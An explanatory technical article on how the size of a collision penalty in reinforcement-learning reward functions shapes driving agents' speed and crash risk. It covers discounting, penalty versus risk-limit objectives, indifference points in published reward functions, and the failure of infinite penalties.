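# Choosing the Size of a Collision Penalty in Reinforcement Learning

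## How reward and penalty steer a driving agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher total scores. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, control robots and, mostly in simulators, drive cars. To train a driving program this way, developers must put a number on each thing that matters about a drive, including crashes. For crashes, they usually use a collision penalty, which is an amount the training software subtracts from the score when the car hits something. The size of the penalty affects how fast the trained car drives and how often it crashes.

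### A car that earns fees and pays fines

OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for research on safer training, with the example of a car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. The agent is the program that controls the car. Many times a second, it receives a description of the car's surroundings and picks an action. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The description each agent receives includes its car's speed, its next two waypoints, and the positions and speeds of the 63 closest objects. Every tenth of a second, the agent picks a steering angle and an acceleration.

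The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. Training changes only the policy, while the road, the fee and the fine stay as the designer set them.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. For the car with fees and fines, the reward is zero after most actions, positive on arrival and sharply negative at a collision. An episode is one run from start to finish. Here that is one trip, but episodes in simulators can be much shorter (20 to 40 seconds in Tartu). The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode.

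A return is the score of a single trip, and it varies even when the policy stays the same, because other drivers do different things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the score of a trip from the score of a policy. A policy's score is its expected return, the average over all the trips it might produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can observe the expected return directly, but the mean return over many trips is a fair estimate. Suppose the reward for completing a trip is 10, the penalty for a crash is 1,000, and a policy completes every trip but crashes on one in a thousand. Then 999 trips return 10 and one returns −990, so the expected return is 9. Training aims to maximize the expected return.

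Two policies can have the same expected return even if any passenger would notice the difference between them. Knox and colleagues imagine rewarding the agent for the share of the route it covers. One policy always stops exactly halfway. Another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both have the same expected return, but they would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway. Training reflects only what the designer wrote into the reward, and this applies to collisions too.

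Most training algorithms also apply a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a work on training driving agents from recorded data, uses 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, and scores driving in stretches of 32 steps. A reward on the last of those steps counts for about 73% of its full value. At the same rate, a reward ten seconds away would count for 37%, and one a minute away for about 0.24%. A collision penalty that far ahead would have almost no effect on the present decision, and neither would the reward for arriving.

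Discounting makes learning easier, and nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed use it. But Knox and colleagues leave it out when they calculate what a reward function implies about a whole trip, so a crash in the twentieth minute counts as much as a crash in the first. Leaving it out is normal practice for tasks that have a natural end.

### How often, and how badly

Many reward functions account for the probability of a collision but not its severity, so a scraped bumper incurs the same penalty as a head-on crash. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives 0.5 for reaching its goal and loses 3.5 for a collision, so one collision cancels the reward from seven successful arrivals. *Beyond Policy Support* replaces the whole score for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the car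 collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area.

Other designers make the penalty grow with speed. In *How to Brake?* (2025), the braking agent's penalty is proportional to the relative velocity of the two vehicles. Sisask and colleagues set the penalty at C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1, and give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint the car reaches. If C is 1, hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) brings a penalty of 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, the most on any agent's route. If C is 0.1, the penalty for the same crash is 0.2, less than the reward for one waypoint.

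The idea of drawing the collision penalty C at random for each simulated car comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), who trained a driving agent at Apple over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They varied the weight on collisions, which also carried an extra penalty for high speed, to fill the roads with agents of different risk tolerance, from very aggressive to very conservative. One network controlled all the agents and received each agent's reward weights as an input. The agents had no other instruction about how careful to be.

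A crash can reduce the agent's total reward by more than the stated penalty. In the Tartu simulator, a collision with another vehicle ends the run when C is 0.5 or more, so the agent also loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. The same penalty of 1 may therefore reduce total reward by different amounts in two simulators if one ends the run at the collision and the other lets the car drive on.

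Collision severity should also be measured separately from collision frequency. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving agent by their average speed at collision, which is 5.27 metres per second for one and 1.95 for the other. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so this gap corresponds to about a sevenfold difference in energy, which a count of collisions would not show. Knox and colleagues make a similar point about public safety statistics, where miles per fatality avoids an ambiguity in miles per collision. A flat penalty is best understood as the penalty for a collision of average severity. If faster driving makes crashes more severe as well as more frequent, a flat penalty discourages speed too little.

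### A price and a cap

A designer can discourage collisions by putting a price on each one or by capping how many the agent may have. The price is the collision penalty, K. The cap is a risk limit, d: the highest expected number of collisions per trip that the designer allows. Write R for the sum of rewards on a trip before any collision penalty, N for the number of collisions on that trip, and E[ ] for the expected value under a given policy. The penalised objective is then

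maximise E[R] − K × E[N]

and the constrained objective is

maximise E[R], subject to E[N] ≤ d.

When ordinary reinforcement learning includes a collision penalty in the reward, collisions affect the ranking of two policies only through their expected number, whether they happen in clusters or singly. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) subtract a coefficient times a cost from the reward at each step. Because expected values add up, the policy's value is then its expected reward minus the coefficient times its expected cost. This requires reward and cost to share the same discount factor, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

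The second objective keeps reward and safety separate. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) formulates it for autonomous driving and allows the cost to be either a physical quantity or a yes/no indicator. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Safety Gym technical paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, uses the indicator and assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction, whatever the robot touched. A cap on this cost limits how often unsafe interactions happen but, like a flat penalty, ignores how severe they are. A designer who wants to limit harm has to make the cost depend on it.

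The expected number of collisions on a trip can be higher than the probability of having one, since a car might crash twice. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one unsafe event never exceeds the expected number of such events. Keeping the expected number of collisions at or below d therefore keeps the probability of a collision at or below d too. The two are equal if the first collision ends the trip.

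K and d have different units. K is an amount of reward per collision, so its effect depends on the scale of everything else in the reward function. If all the other rewards double, the same K deters half as much. A limit of one collision in 10,000 trips means the same thing whatever the rewards are. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the general point that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, has no meaning on its own, and does not specify the level the designer wants. OpenAI drew the same contrast in its car example. In the ordinary approach, the designer picks a penalty that stays the same throughout training. With a risk limit, the designer picks the collision rate, and an algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent meets it.

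### The example trip

A simple example makes the effect of K easy to calculate. A car has four options for one trip: stay parked, or drive at a slow, medium or fast pace. Each option has an expected reward before the penalty and a probability of collision. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic clear. Rewards are not discounted, a trip has at most one collision, and every collision is equally severe.

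| Option | Expected reward before penalty | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.0001 |
| Medium | 9 | 0.0003 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.0013 |

The expected return of an option is its reward minus its collision probability times the collision penalty K. At K = 3,000, driving fast has an expected return of 10 − 0.0013 × 3,000 = 6.1. Medium has 8.1 and slow has 7.7, so medium is best. The same calculation at other penalties gives these results:

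| Penalty K | Parked | Slow | Medium | Fast | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Fast |
| 500 | 0 | 7.95 | 8.85 | 9.35 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 | Fast and medium tie |
| 3,000 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 6.1 | Medium |
| 5,000 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Medium and slow tie |
| 20,000 | 0 | 6 | 3 | −16 | Slow |
| 80,000 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −94 | Slow and parked tie |
| 100,000 | 0 | −2 | −21 | −120 | Parked |

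The best policy changes at the values of K where two policies tie, and each value is the extra reward divided by the added collision probability. Driving fast instead of at medium speed earns 1 more and adds 0.001 to the collision probability, so the two tie when K is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Driving at medium speed instead of slowly also earns 1 more but adds only 0.0002, so those tie at 5,000. Driving slowly instead of staying parked earns 8 more and adds 0.0001, so those tie at 80,000. Above that, the best policy is to stay parked.

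Changing the penalty K affects behaviour only when K crosses a switching point. Raising K from 6,000 to 79,000 lowers the expected return of slow driving from 7.4 to 0.1, but slow remains the best option, so the car crashes exactly as often as before. Raising K from 999 to 1,001 changes the best option from fast to medium and cuts the collision probability by about 77%. These jumps are exaggerated because the agent has only four options. A real agent can vary its speed and following distance by small amounts, so its behaviour may change more smoothly, though not necessarily in proportion to K.

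A risk limit can be applied directly to the same table. With d = 0.0005, fast driving exceeds the limit and medium is the best remaining option. With d = 0.0002, an agent that must use one option for every trip drives slowly. An agent free to alternate could do slightly better by driving slowly on half its trips and at medium speed on the other half, which averages exactly 0.0002 collisions and a reward of 8.5 per trip.

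Tessler and colleagues ran a simulated experiment with a similar structure. A rover has to cross a grid to a goal, the shorter routes pass more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode with a penalty. The task is to find the penalty that makes the rover take the shortest path that keeps its probability of failure at or below a chosen threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01, and the rover took a safer route with the lower one.

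In the example trip, a designer who wants the car to drive at medium pace can pick any K between 1,000 and 5,000 from the table. Outside such examples the designer has no table, because a driving agent has an enormous number of possible policies, and the designer learns how often one of them crashes only by training it and letting it drive. Ray and colleagues observe that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty in a way that anyone could check before training. The designer therefore has to choose the penalty before seeing the behaviour it produces. Too small a penalty produces unsafe driving, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything.

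## The collision risk that a finite penalty accepts

Before training starts, the designer can calculate how much collision risk the rewards make worth taking. For any finite penalty, that risk is greater than zero, provided a completed trip scores higher than staying parked.

In the example trip at K = 3,000, one extra unit of reward justifies up to 1/3,000, or about 0.00033, of extra collision probability. At K = 79,000, it justifies only about 0.0000127. The slow trip is worth 8 units, which at this K justifies a collision probability of up to about 0.000101, just above the trip's risk of 0.0001.

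### The indifference point

The general rule behind this is the continuity axiom of utility theory, the mathematical study of choice under risk. Knox and colleagues take it from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose outcome A is worse than B, and B is worse than C. According to the axiom, there is some probability p at which a rational agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.

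Whether people satisfy the axiom is open to dispute, but an agent that maximises expected return always does. Every outcome has a finite score, and the average of two scores, weighted by their odds, moves smoothly from one to the other as the odds change, so it passes through every score in between.

Knox and colleagues apply the axiom to three ways a trip can go. In the worst, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the middle one it stays parked, and in the best it arrives. Write q for the probability of the crash. Driving and staying parked tie when

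parked = (1 − q) × success + q × crash

where each word stands for the return of that outcome. Solving for q gives the indifference point:

q = (success − parked) / (success − crash)

Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked exactly when the real collision probability is below q. The numerator of q is the value of the trip, and the penalty appears only in the denominator. Raising the penalty therefore brings q closer to zero, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

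A designer can still bring the accepted collision risk to zero with a finite penalty by giving no reward for making the trip. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward function, which gives −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. A parked car gets the best possible score, and the agent barely learned to move. It averaged 14 metres per episode during training, compared with 1,347 for the paper's own agent.

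### From a penalty to kilometres per crash

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, with the reward building up evenly along the way, and a collision loses 100. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 and loses 100, so its return is −50. A parked car gets 0. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected return when the probability of a halfway crash is 100 / 150, or two thirds.

A policy that crashes on two trips out of three does as well as staying parked, because the two trips that end in a crash return a total of −100 and the completed trip returns 100. The three trips cover 20 km in total, so the car crashes once every 10 km. A penalty equal to the reward for a whole trip therefore makes driving better than staying parked at any crash rate below one per 10 km, even though the penalty may look severe to the person who picks it.

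Knox and colleagues use a formula for this conversion. Written with q, it is

km per collision = ((1 − q) / q + 0.5) × trip length

The first term is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ended in the crash. When reward builds up evenly with distance and a parked car scores 0, the formula reduces to the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, regardless of the trip's length or where the crash happens. Here the reward is 10 per kilometre, so a penalty of 100 gives 10 km per crash. Requiring at least 500,000 km per crash takes a penalty of 5,000,000, which equals the reward for 50,000 completed trips.

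The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which driving is still worth as much as staying parked, and a trained car may crash far less often. In the example trip at K = 3,000, medium speed would beat staying parked at any collision probability below 0.003, but its actual probability is a tenth of that. The gap is much wider in the Tartu simulator. For the agents with the highest collision weight, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 36 km/h equals the reward for eight waypoints, which Sisask and colleagues space about five seconds apart. Leaving aside the smaller reward terms, driving would therefore score the same as staying parked with one such crash every 40 seconds. Yet Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose reward function was the model for the Tartu one, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road.

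Where careful driving gives up little reward, as it seems to in these simulators, the best policy is much safer than the worst policy that still scores higher than staying parked. The indifference point matters more when the car has no safe way to make the trip. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. A car with an indifference point of one crash per 10 km would drive in almost any weather.

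### Nine published reward functions

Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and chose 10 to examine closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and its rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other papers' authors. They excluded one paper because a collision appeared impossible in its task. The table gives the estimated returns for the remaining nine.

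| Task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Km per collision at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| Town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | None |
| Highway driving, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | None |
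| End-to-end town driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | None |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

The estimates assume that the crash comes exactly halfway through the trip, that rewards are undiscounted, and that the car drives well and incurs no avoidable penalties before the crash. Where the reward depends on how well the car drives, Knox and colleagues generally use the highest possible value, or one at least as good as the best result in the paper being assessed. They take the trip length from that paper where they can, and otherwise estimate it, with 1 km as the fallback. Assuming high rewards makes driving look more attractive, which biases the estimates against the reward functions, but most of the margins in the table are too wide for this to change the result.

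The first test compares only the crash and the parked car. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. Seven of the nine reward functions instead give a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through every trip than to a parked one, so they have no indifference point.

One of the seven comes from a racing video game and has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The other six penalise collisions, but too lightly relative to their other rewards. The 2018 town-driving function subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the added reward offsets the penalty in less than 0.2 seconds. The 2017 function adds 1 per metre. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues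 assume, it subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck, which equals the reward for travelling a fiftieth of a millimetre.

The second test applies to the two reward functions that rank the outcomes correctly. In the intersection task, the car gets 1 for reaching the other side and loses 10 for a collision. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when about one crossing attempt in six ends in a crash, or one crash per 110 metres.

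The crowd-driving function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, is the strictest of the nine. Its penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At the car's average speed of about 1.35 m/s, the penalty is more than 2,300. A car that stands still until the two-minute limit loses 120 in reward, so setting off is worth the risk if no more than about one trip in 26 ends in a crash. Each trip is about 40 metres long, which gives the 1.02 km in the table.

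For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive between police-reported collisions. To roughly estimate the crash rate of a legally drunk teenager, they took the rate per kilometre for 16–17-year-olds, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. All nine reward functions would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes as often as this teenager. Even the LeTS-Drive function would do so for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

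The comparison is uneven, because police reports miss many minor bumps, while the LeTS-Drive penalty applies to any contact with a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle. But unreported scrapes are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. The figures imply roughly one collision every 2,000 km for the drunk teenager and one every 75,000 km for the sober one. In the 10 km trip example, the penalty would have to be about 20,000 to match the drunk teenager and about 750,000 to match the sober one.

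Most of these designers probably did not mean to approve such crash rates. Most of those who described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned the numbers until the agent drove acceptably. A lenient penalty can also help an agent that is just starting to learn.

### A reward function from 2025

The papers in that survey date from 2017 to 2020. Anyone who repeats the test on newer work should first check whether the reward function includes the whole safety requirement. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train an agent that must also keep a separate cost below a threshold. The cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. An indifference point calculated from their rewards alone would understate how strict the agent's task is.

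*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) sets no separate limit of this kind. It uses PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises expected return, and builds hard constraints into the reward by ending the episode when the car breaks one. The agent earns the percentage of the route it completes, up to a total of 100. Lesser violations such as speeding reduce what it earns while they last. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1.

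A completed route therefore returns 100, a crash halfway returns 49, and a parked car gets 0. This function also fails the first test, because any crash after the first 1% of the route (10 metres on a 1 km route) returns more than staying parked.

The trained car was nonetheless safer than others of its kind. On a benchmark of 36 simulated routes, its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, about a seventh of the 2.42 recorded for Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning system. Its rate of collisions with pedestrians was 0.01, against Roach's 0.45. The penalty of 1 can hardly explain this. A car that crashes halfway also loses the 50 it would have earned on the rest of the route, so it ends up with 51 less than if it had driven on safely.

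Another reward function rules out a preference for parking by design. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the collision penalty at 20 or half the reward the car has earned so far, whichever is smaller. A car that has earned 10 loses 5, and there is no penalty if it has earned nothing. The penalty never reduces a positive score to zero, so a designer who looked only at the 20 would overestimate the deterrent.

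### When a crash ends the episode

When a collision ends the episode, the car loses future reward, and the amount depends on how far into the trip the collision happens. With the reward function in *CaRL*, a crash at the very start leaves the car with 101 less reward than completing the route. The loss is 51 halfway, 11 with a tenth of the route left, and little more than 1 at the end, although the same crash may injure the same people at any of these points.

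When Jaeger and colleagues moved their method to nuPlan, a simulator whose runs always last 15 seconds, a car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so it had little incentive to avoid crashing in the remaining time. They added a small constant reward for every frame the car survived.

An episode may also end because time runs out, and designers can treat this differently from a collision. When time runs out in the Tartu simulator, Sisask and colleagues add an estimate of the reward the car would have earned afterwards, so the car loses nothing. They add no such estimate after a collision. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, end an episode after a collision and also when the car has been driving too slowly for too long. If parking also ends the episode, the car can lose future reward by parking as well as by crashing, which again changes how the two compare.

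Lost future reward may deter collisions even without an explicit penalty. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues set the penalty to zero and ended the episode at a collision. The car could earn up to 1 at every step, so if it crashed, it lost the reward it could have earned during the rest of the drive. Collision rates stayed low. The lost reward was probably not the only cause, because the training reward also depended on models' estimates of how dangerous the scene looked. When the estimated danger was high, the car earned the most at a lower speed.

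Work by Sisask and colleagues at Tartu suggests that the reward an agent loses when a collision ends its run sometimes adds little to the penalty's effect. Each of their agents has a separate weight for hitting the edge of the road, and the collision ends the run if that weight is 0.5 or more. Agents with very low weights left the road more often, but the researchers found no further difference above 0.25, and so no visible drop at 0.5, where collisions start to end the run. Their explanation is that a car gains little by hitting the road edge, so even a modest penalty is enough.

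Many designers subtract a little reward at every step so that the car doesn't dawdle. A crash that ends the episode also ends these losses, so crashing gives a higher return whenever the collision penalty is smaller than the total the car would still lose by continuing. LeTS-Drive avoids this because waiting can lose at most 120 within the time limit, while the smallest collision penalty is 500.

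Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, the 2020 town-driving reward function with a motion planner gives a permanently stuck car a higher score for crashing at once than for waiting. A stationary car loses about 10 per second, mostly for falling short of its desired speed. Colliding and running out of time carry the same penalty of 50, so crashing at once avoids a further loss of about 10 for every second remaining. A larger collision penalty or a smaller penalty for waiting would fix this.

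### Distant crashes count for less

At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts for 37% of the stated penalty. Those 100 steps last 10 seconds if each step is a tenth of a second, 20 seconds in the intersection task and 40 seconds in the roundabout task. Two designers who use the same penalty and discount factor can therefore get agents that look ahead by different amounts of time if their step lengths differ.

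The 2018 town-driving reward function uses a discount factor of 0.9 per step, with 0.1-second steps. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the Tartu simulator, needs just over four seconds to stop. Discounting therefore reduces the collision penalty from 100 to between 1 and 2 at about the last moment when braking could prevent the crash.

Discounting also limits how much future reward the car can lose by crashing. The same car earns 60 per step at 60 km/h. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 600 even if the drive never ends. A collision thus reduces the car's return by the stated penalty of 100 plus up to about 600 in lost reward, which is not in the list of penalties.

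In the 10 km trip example, a car that averages 50 km/h reaches the halfway point after 3,600 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, even a penalty of 5,000,000 at that point is worth about a billionth of a unit at the start of the trip. Discounting doesn't by itself make the car reckless, because if reward and risk both build up evenly along the road, it shrinks them equally, and driving still breaks even at 500,000 km per crash.

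Discounting can make a risky action worthwhile to the agent when the reward comes immediately and the risk comes later. Suppose that pulling out to overtake earns a reward of 1 at once and creates a 0.002 probability of a head-on collision ten seconds later, with a penalty of 1,000. Without discounting, the expected penalty is 2, so overtaking is a bad choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps per second, the expected penalty shrinks to about 0.73, and overtaking becomes a good choice. Knox and colleagues' test would not show this because it leaves out discounting. A designer who wants to know what the agent is optimising has to repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training.

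Some designers reduce the penalty for distant crashes on purpose. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move and divides the collision penalty by the number of steps until the crash. A crash ten steps ahead incurs a tenth of the penalty, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 would leave about 90% of it. The paper justifies this because a collision far ahead in a simulation is less likely to happen in practice. This sensibly allows for uncertain predictions, but it also reduces the penalty for a distant crash that the planner has predicted correctly.

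## Why an infinite penalty leaves no acceptable way to drive

With any finite penalty, there is some collision risk that the agent would accept for the sake of a completed trip. A designer who thinks that no trip is worth a crash might therefore make the penalty infinite. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected return.
2. Every way of driving has some probability of a collision.
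3. A collision counts as minus infinity.

Minus infinity times any positive probability is still minus infinity, and adding a finite reward makes no difference. Every way of driving therefore has an expected return of minus infinity, however careful it is. In the example trip, slow driving scores no better than fast driving. Parking has the highest expected return, 0, because it has no collision risk.

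Only the second premise depends on what roads are like. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They describe a car on a highway surrounded by other cars, where no action can guarantee that none of them will hit it. Every highway with more than two lanes leads to such positions, so forbidding them, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

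Even a parked car is not perfectly safe, since another driver can back into it. Suppose the probability of this during the example trip is one in a billion. Parking then scores minus infinity too, and all four options tie. The table compares the infinite penalty with a finite penalty of a trillion.

| Option | Collision probability | Expected return, K = 1 trillion | Expected return, K infinite |
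|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0.000000001 | −1,000 | −∞ |
| Slow | 0.0001 | About −100 million | −∞ |
| Medium | 0.0003 | About −300 million | −∞ |
| Fast | 0.0013 | About −1.3 billion | −∞ |

Both penalties are far too large for a car that has to make trips. But with the finite penalty, riskier options still score worse, so if the owner insists on making the trip, the car drives slowly. With the infinite penalty, every way of making the trip scores equally badly, so the car has no reason to drive slowly.

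The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives a medical version. A doctor can choose among three medicines, each of which cures an otherwise fatal disease. The probability of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for one, 0.01 for another and 0.00000001 for the last. The last is clearly the right choice, but if a death counts as infinitely bad, all three are equally bad and the doctor may give any of them. Smith adds that two deaths would then be no worse than one. Similarly, a designer who sets an infinite penalty for a scraped bumper cannot set a larger one for hitting a pedestrian.

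An infinite penalty also violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble with a positive probability of a crash is as good as staying parked. This violation alone may not trouble the designer, since, as Smith notes, many people would say that nobody should risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, however unlikely that outcome is. The practical problem is that the agent has no basis for choosing between careful and careless driving.

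### When some policy never crashes

The argument fails where the car can avoid collisions with certainty, as it might on an empty test track or in a simulator where the other cars follow fixed rules. An infinite penalty then makes the agent choose whichever policy earns the most reward without ever crashing, but a finite penalty can do the same.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when a finite penalty is enough to prevent avoidable failures. It starts from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall leaves this set before it crashes, when the remaining distance becomes shorter than its braking distance. The paper proves that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible, and earns as much as any policy that always avoids it.

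The proof requires that the current state and action fully determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that the system can continue for only a limited time once failure has become unavoidable.

The time limit matters because a doomed car can keep earning reward until it crashes, while discounting shrinks the penalty that is coming. When time passes in steps, a penalty above the following value is large enough:

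p* = [r × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (a − b) / γ − V] / γ^T

Here γ is the discount factor, T is the largest number of steps a doomed car can last, and r is the highest reward per step in a doomed state. V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any safe starting point. Finally, a is the highest reward for an action that leads to a doomed state, and b is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a safe one.

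The last division, by γ^T, often has the largest effect. If a doomed car can last 40 steps (four seconds at ten steps per second), this division multiplies the bracket by about 1.5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and by about 68 at 0.9.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 per second while falling off the near edge. The penalty comes when it hits the ground. Suppose crossing the shelf takes five seconds and discounting shrinks rewards to about 37% with each second of delay. Their formula then gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a one-second fall and about 39 for a three-second fall. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. For a car, that means penalising it for coming closer to an obstacle than its braking distance.

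The threshold also depends on the other rewards. In a simulated satellite task, Massiani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 per step for staying near the right height, whatever the satellite's speed. The satellite could earn this reward on its way to a crash, so the penalty had to be at least 111 to prevent crashes. When they rewarded only coming to rest at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough. A driving agent rewarded for speed can likewise keep earning reward after it can no longer stop in time.

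Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as some states let the system avoid failure whatever the disturbance. Where no such states exist, they recommend limiting the risk and expect a failure penalty to make the resulting policy worse. If Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right about highways, public roads have no such states. It is also an open question whether the result holds for policies that neural networks represent only approximately.

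Many training algorithms add a bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied, known as entropy regularisation. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty removes these unsafe actions completely, but a large enough one makes them as rare as the designer likes. An agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is then safe. In one test, a simulated hopping robot received a penalty of 500 for entering an unhealthy state, such as a fall. When the bonus for variety was high, training sometimes produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

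Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, subtract a penalty from every run whose total cost exceeds an allowance. They prove that an infinite penalty has the same effect as a worst-case constraint, under which no possible run of the policy may exceed the allowance. Their example is an electric car that must never run out of charge before reaching a charging station.

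They also calculate finite penalties that keep the probability of a violation below a chosen level. In the example trip, parking is again riskless and returns 0, so the best option must return at least 0. No option earns more than 10 before the penalty, so the best option's expected penalty cannot exceed 10 and its collision probability cannot exceed 10/K. With a penalty of K = 50,000, the limit is 0.0002. This is only an upper bound, and any K above 5,000 already rules out medium and fast driving. Once K passes 100,000, the bound is below the risk of slow driving, and only parking meets it.

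A designer can also replace the penalty with a hard constraint that removes unsafe actions. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives the agent a damage signal, separate from the reward, for learning which actions to rule out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an action's barrier value is zero if the agent is certain to stay within its damage allowance, and minus infinity if it has any chance of exceeding it. The agent then maximises reward among the actions with a value of zero. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent with finitely many states and actions can learn these values in finite expected time. With an allowance of zero on a public road, every driving action would have a value of minus infinity, and the agent would again have nothing to choose from.

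### Absolute prohibitions in ethics

Absolute prohibitions raise a similar problem in moral philosophy. Some theories forbid certain kinds of acts, such as knowingly punishing an innocent person, whatever good they might do. Critics ask what these theories imply about an act that might or might not be of a forbidden kind.

Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) traces the debate back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which discussed the problem for theories of natural rights. Dennis McKerlie concluded in 1986 that rights-based theories cannot handle risk at all. According to Lee-Stronach, Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that the problem affects almost all contemporary moral theories. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) applied it to absolutism with the case of a skier who is endangering several people's lives. A bystander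 can save them only by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether the skier is creating the danger on purpose.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules an absolutist could adopt for acts that might be of a forbidden kind. The first forbids an act if there is any chance that it is of that kind. Almost every act carries some such chance, so this rule forbids nearly everything, and a car following it would never drive. The second forbids an act only if it is certain to be of that kind. Almost nothing is certain, so this rule would hardly ever apply, and a car following it would ignore every collision that isn't certain. The third forbids an act if the risk exceeds some threshold, so a car following it would ignore collision risks below that level.

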